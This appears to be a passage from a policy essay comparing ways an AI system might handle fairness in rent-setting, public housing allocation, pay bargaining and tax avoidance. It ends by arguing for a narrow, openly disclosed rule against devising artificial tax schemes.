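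| Weights on request | Designs the scheme | $1,400 unless the landlord sets weights | Uses the office's weights | $48,000 unless the employer sets weights |
| Default fairness | Unclear, because tax law already exists | $1,300 if the limit is half the increase | Ranks by need if the office has no criteria | $52,500 if the limit is an even split |

#### Rent-setting

Competition law can prevent some high rents even when an AI system serves only its principal and follows no distributive rule. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage, alleging that its pricing system helped landlords use one another's private data to keep rents high.

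In Ben's case, however, the landlord can act alone. If he raises the rent by $200, the city's benefit passes to him. A rule that protects institutions only from tax avoidance would allow this. A broader rule might forbid the system from charging people more because they receive a benefit, so Ben would pay the same as a neighbour without one. That rule is much closer to a fairness rule, and it would still let the landlord raise everyone's rent to $1,400 if the other tenants would pay it.

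Disclosure could backfire, because if the system tells the landlord that people on benefits rarely move, he learns where he can raise rents most. Telling the city would be more useful, since it could redesign the benefit or build more homes. But the system could share the landlord's data only with his permission or under a legal duty to report, so this option works best alongside a law that creates that duty.

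With default fairness, Ben and his 39 neighbours each pay $1,300 a month instead of $1,400. This costs the landlord $48,000 a year, which is a good reason to switch to software without the rule.

#### Public housing

The options differ least when a housing office gives clear instructions. The US Congress has already made part of the distributive choice by requiring that at least 40 percent of the families a housing authority admits to public housing each year have extremely low incomes. A system that stays within the law has to help the office meet that target whichever option its developer chose. If the office also ranks families with a points system, all five options produce the same list.

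These approaches lead to different behavior if officials just ask the system to fill the apartments "fairly". A system that serves its principal should ask what they mean. With a disclosure rule, it could show them that two of the ten apartments would go to families in shelters if it ranked applicants by waiting time, and six if by risk of homelessness. With default fairness, it would rank applicants by risk of homelessness until officials told it otherwise. Asking is usually better because officials can answer within a day, but a default would be useful after a flood, when families need homes that night.

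#### Pay bargaining

The cost of default fairness is most direct in pay bargaining. The employer pays Ben $4,500 a year more than it needed to, and would probably prefer an agent that didn't concede the money. Ben would have the same complaint if his own agent conceded money to a struggling small employer.

The rule also needs a definition of "worse-off". If it favours whoever has the weaker agent, it could help a surgeon using a free app at the expense of a small charity with a stronger agent. If it favours whoever has less money, the agent has to find out how much each side has, and both sides have a reason to appear poorer than they are.

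Disclosure doesn't require an agent to reveal its principal's secrets. The employer's agent could tell the employer that $48,000 is $4,500 less than a colleague earns for the same work, which might persuade the employer to offer more. But telling Ben that the employer would pay $60,000 would betray the employer.

Legislators can help the weaker side more simply. Colorado has required employers to include pay ranges in job advertisements since 2021. If the range for Ben's job is $50,000 to $60,000, even a weak agent can identify $48,000 as too low. Each side's agent can still bargain as hard as the law allows.

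### When a default would end

The words "until institutions act" make default fairness sound temporary, but it is hard to say what counts as acting. Legislatures have passed laws on rents, wages and taxes for centuries, so if any law on the subject ends the default, the default would almost never apply. If only a law that mentions AI pricing counts, the developer's rule would stay in place even after a legislature considered such a law and rejected it. The developer could count a rejection as acting, or set an end date of, say, two years.

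The rule's place in the chain of command matters just as much. At the guideline level, a landlord who asked for the highest possible revenue would override it without knowing it existed. At the root level, he couldn't override it, and it would become the kind of levy to which the authority objection applies. At the user level, he could turn it off, but only by saying so explicitly. This level seems best, because it leaves the choice with him and creates a record of it. But the rule wouldn't do much for Ben if most landlords turned it off.

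A developer can at least change a default quickly. OpenAI updated its Model Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026, so it could remove a rule soon after a legislature passed a law to replace it, or just as quickly because a large customer complained.

### Should a model protect the tax base?

Of the five options, only protecting institutions clearly changes the tax case. The argument for it is that a developer who leaves fairness to taxes and transfers shouldn't also sell a system that makes the taxes easy to escape. The $20,000 Ana saves would pay for ten transfers of $2,000 to people like Ben.

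AI also makes tax avoidance cheap enough for many more people. Suppose 10,000 people could each save $50,000 a year with an artificial scheme, and a million people with less wealth could each save $5,000. Only the first group uses the scheme when accountants charge $15,000 a year to run it, but both groups use it if an AI model does the work for $100.

| Yearly cost of using the scheme | Who uses it | Lost revenue |
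|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10,000 people | $500 million |
| $100 | 1,010,000 people | $5.5 billion |

The figures are invented, but high fees currently limit how many people can use complicated schemes. Legislators may have tolerated some gaps because few people could exploit them.

A model also needs less authority to follow a rule against artificial schemes than to follow a fairness rule. The legislature has already decided how much tax people like Ana should pay, and the model would decline to help her get around that decision. Britain's main professional bodies for tax advisers have had a similar rule since 2017. Their members must not create, encourage or promote highly artificial schemes that exploit shortcomings in the law, or schemes that defeat Parliament's clear intention. A developer could see such a rule as part of the duty to support just institutions.

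The main argument against the rule is that Ana is doing nothing illegal. In 1934 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that there is not even "a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". OpenAI's tobacco example supports this argument, because a user with a legal aim shouldn't have to justify it to the model. A tax adviser that secretly withheld the best legal plan would also be deceiving Ana, so a model that follows this rule has to tell her that it won't help with some kinds of plan.

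The model would often have to guess what legislators intended. Legislators want people to save for retirement, so the model should obviously explain the tax relief on pension contributions. But they may have left a gap elsewhere in the law on purpose, perhaps to please an industry, or disagreed about it. A model that guessed wrongly would take away a benefit that legislators meant Ana to have.

Refusing also wouldn't stop the richest people from using the loophole. In the example, the 10,000 people who can save $50,000 would go back to their accountants and still save $35,000 after paying them. The million less wealthy people would each lose the chance to save $4,900. The treasury would keep $5 billion, which could help Ben a lot, but once again only people who could afford an accountant would be able to use the loophole.

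Some people might hope that AI will force legislators to close loopholes by making them too expensive to ignore, but this would save money only if legislators acted quickly. A loophole that costs the treasury $500 million a year loses $10 billion over 20 years. If AI raises the cost to $5.5 billion a year, the treasury comes out ahead only if legislators close the loophole within about 22 months, which is optimistic. The carried-interest loophole, for example, lets investment fund managers pay a lower tax rate on much of their income. Members of Congress proposed closing it in 2007, and it survived the large tax law of 2025.

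Reporting the loophole gives legislators the same warning before the government loses the revenue. Britain has required promoters of certain tax schemes to report them to the tax authority since 2004, and the United States has similar rules. An AI developer that reported loopholes could leave out the user's name, but it should disclose the policy in advance, since Ana might reasonably expect her tax questions to stay private.

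The label "legal" might also be wrong. Hand's sentence about patriotic duty comes from a case in which he ruled against the taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory. She had set up a company that existed for less than a week and did nothing except reduce her tax. Ana's chain of companies might fail in court for much the same reason. Even a model that only serves its principal should tell her this, because if she lost, she could owe the tax she had saved, plus interest and a penalty.

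These arguments support a narrow version of the rule. The model would refuse to invent artificial schemes or help someone market them to thousands of people. If Ana asked about a known scheme, it would accurately explain how the scheme works and how a court might treat it. It would also help her claim every relief that legislators clearly intended. This would prevent the model from searching the whole tax code for new gaps on behalf of a million users at once, though it wouldn't stop all avoidance.

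Protecting institutions should also include helping people use them. The US tax authority estimates that about one in five people who qualify for the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, don't claim it. If Ben asks a model to check his tax return, the model should mention the credit even if he has never heard of it.

The rule shouldn't stop a model from helping voters seek changes to taxes. If Ana wants help writing to her senator in favour of lower taxes, the model should help her as readily as it would help Ben ask for higher benefits.
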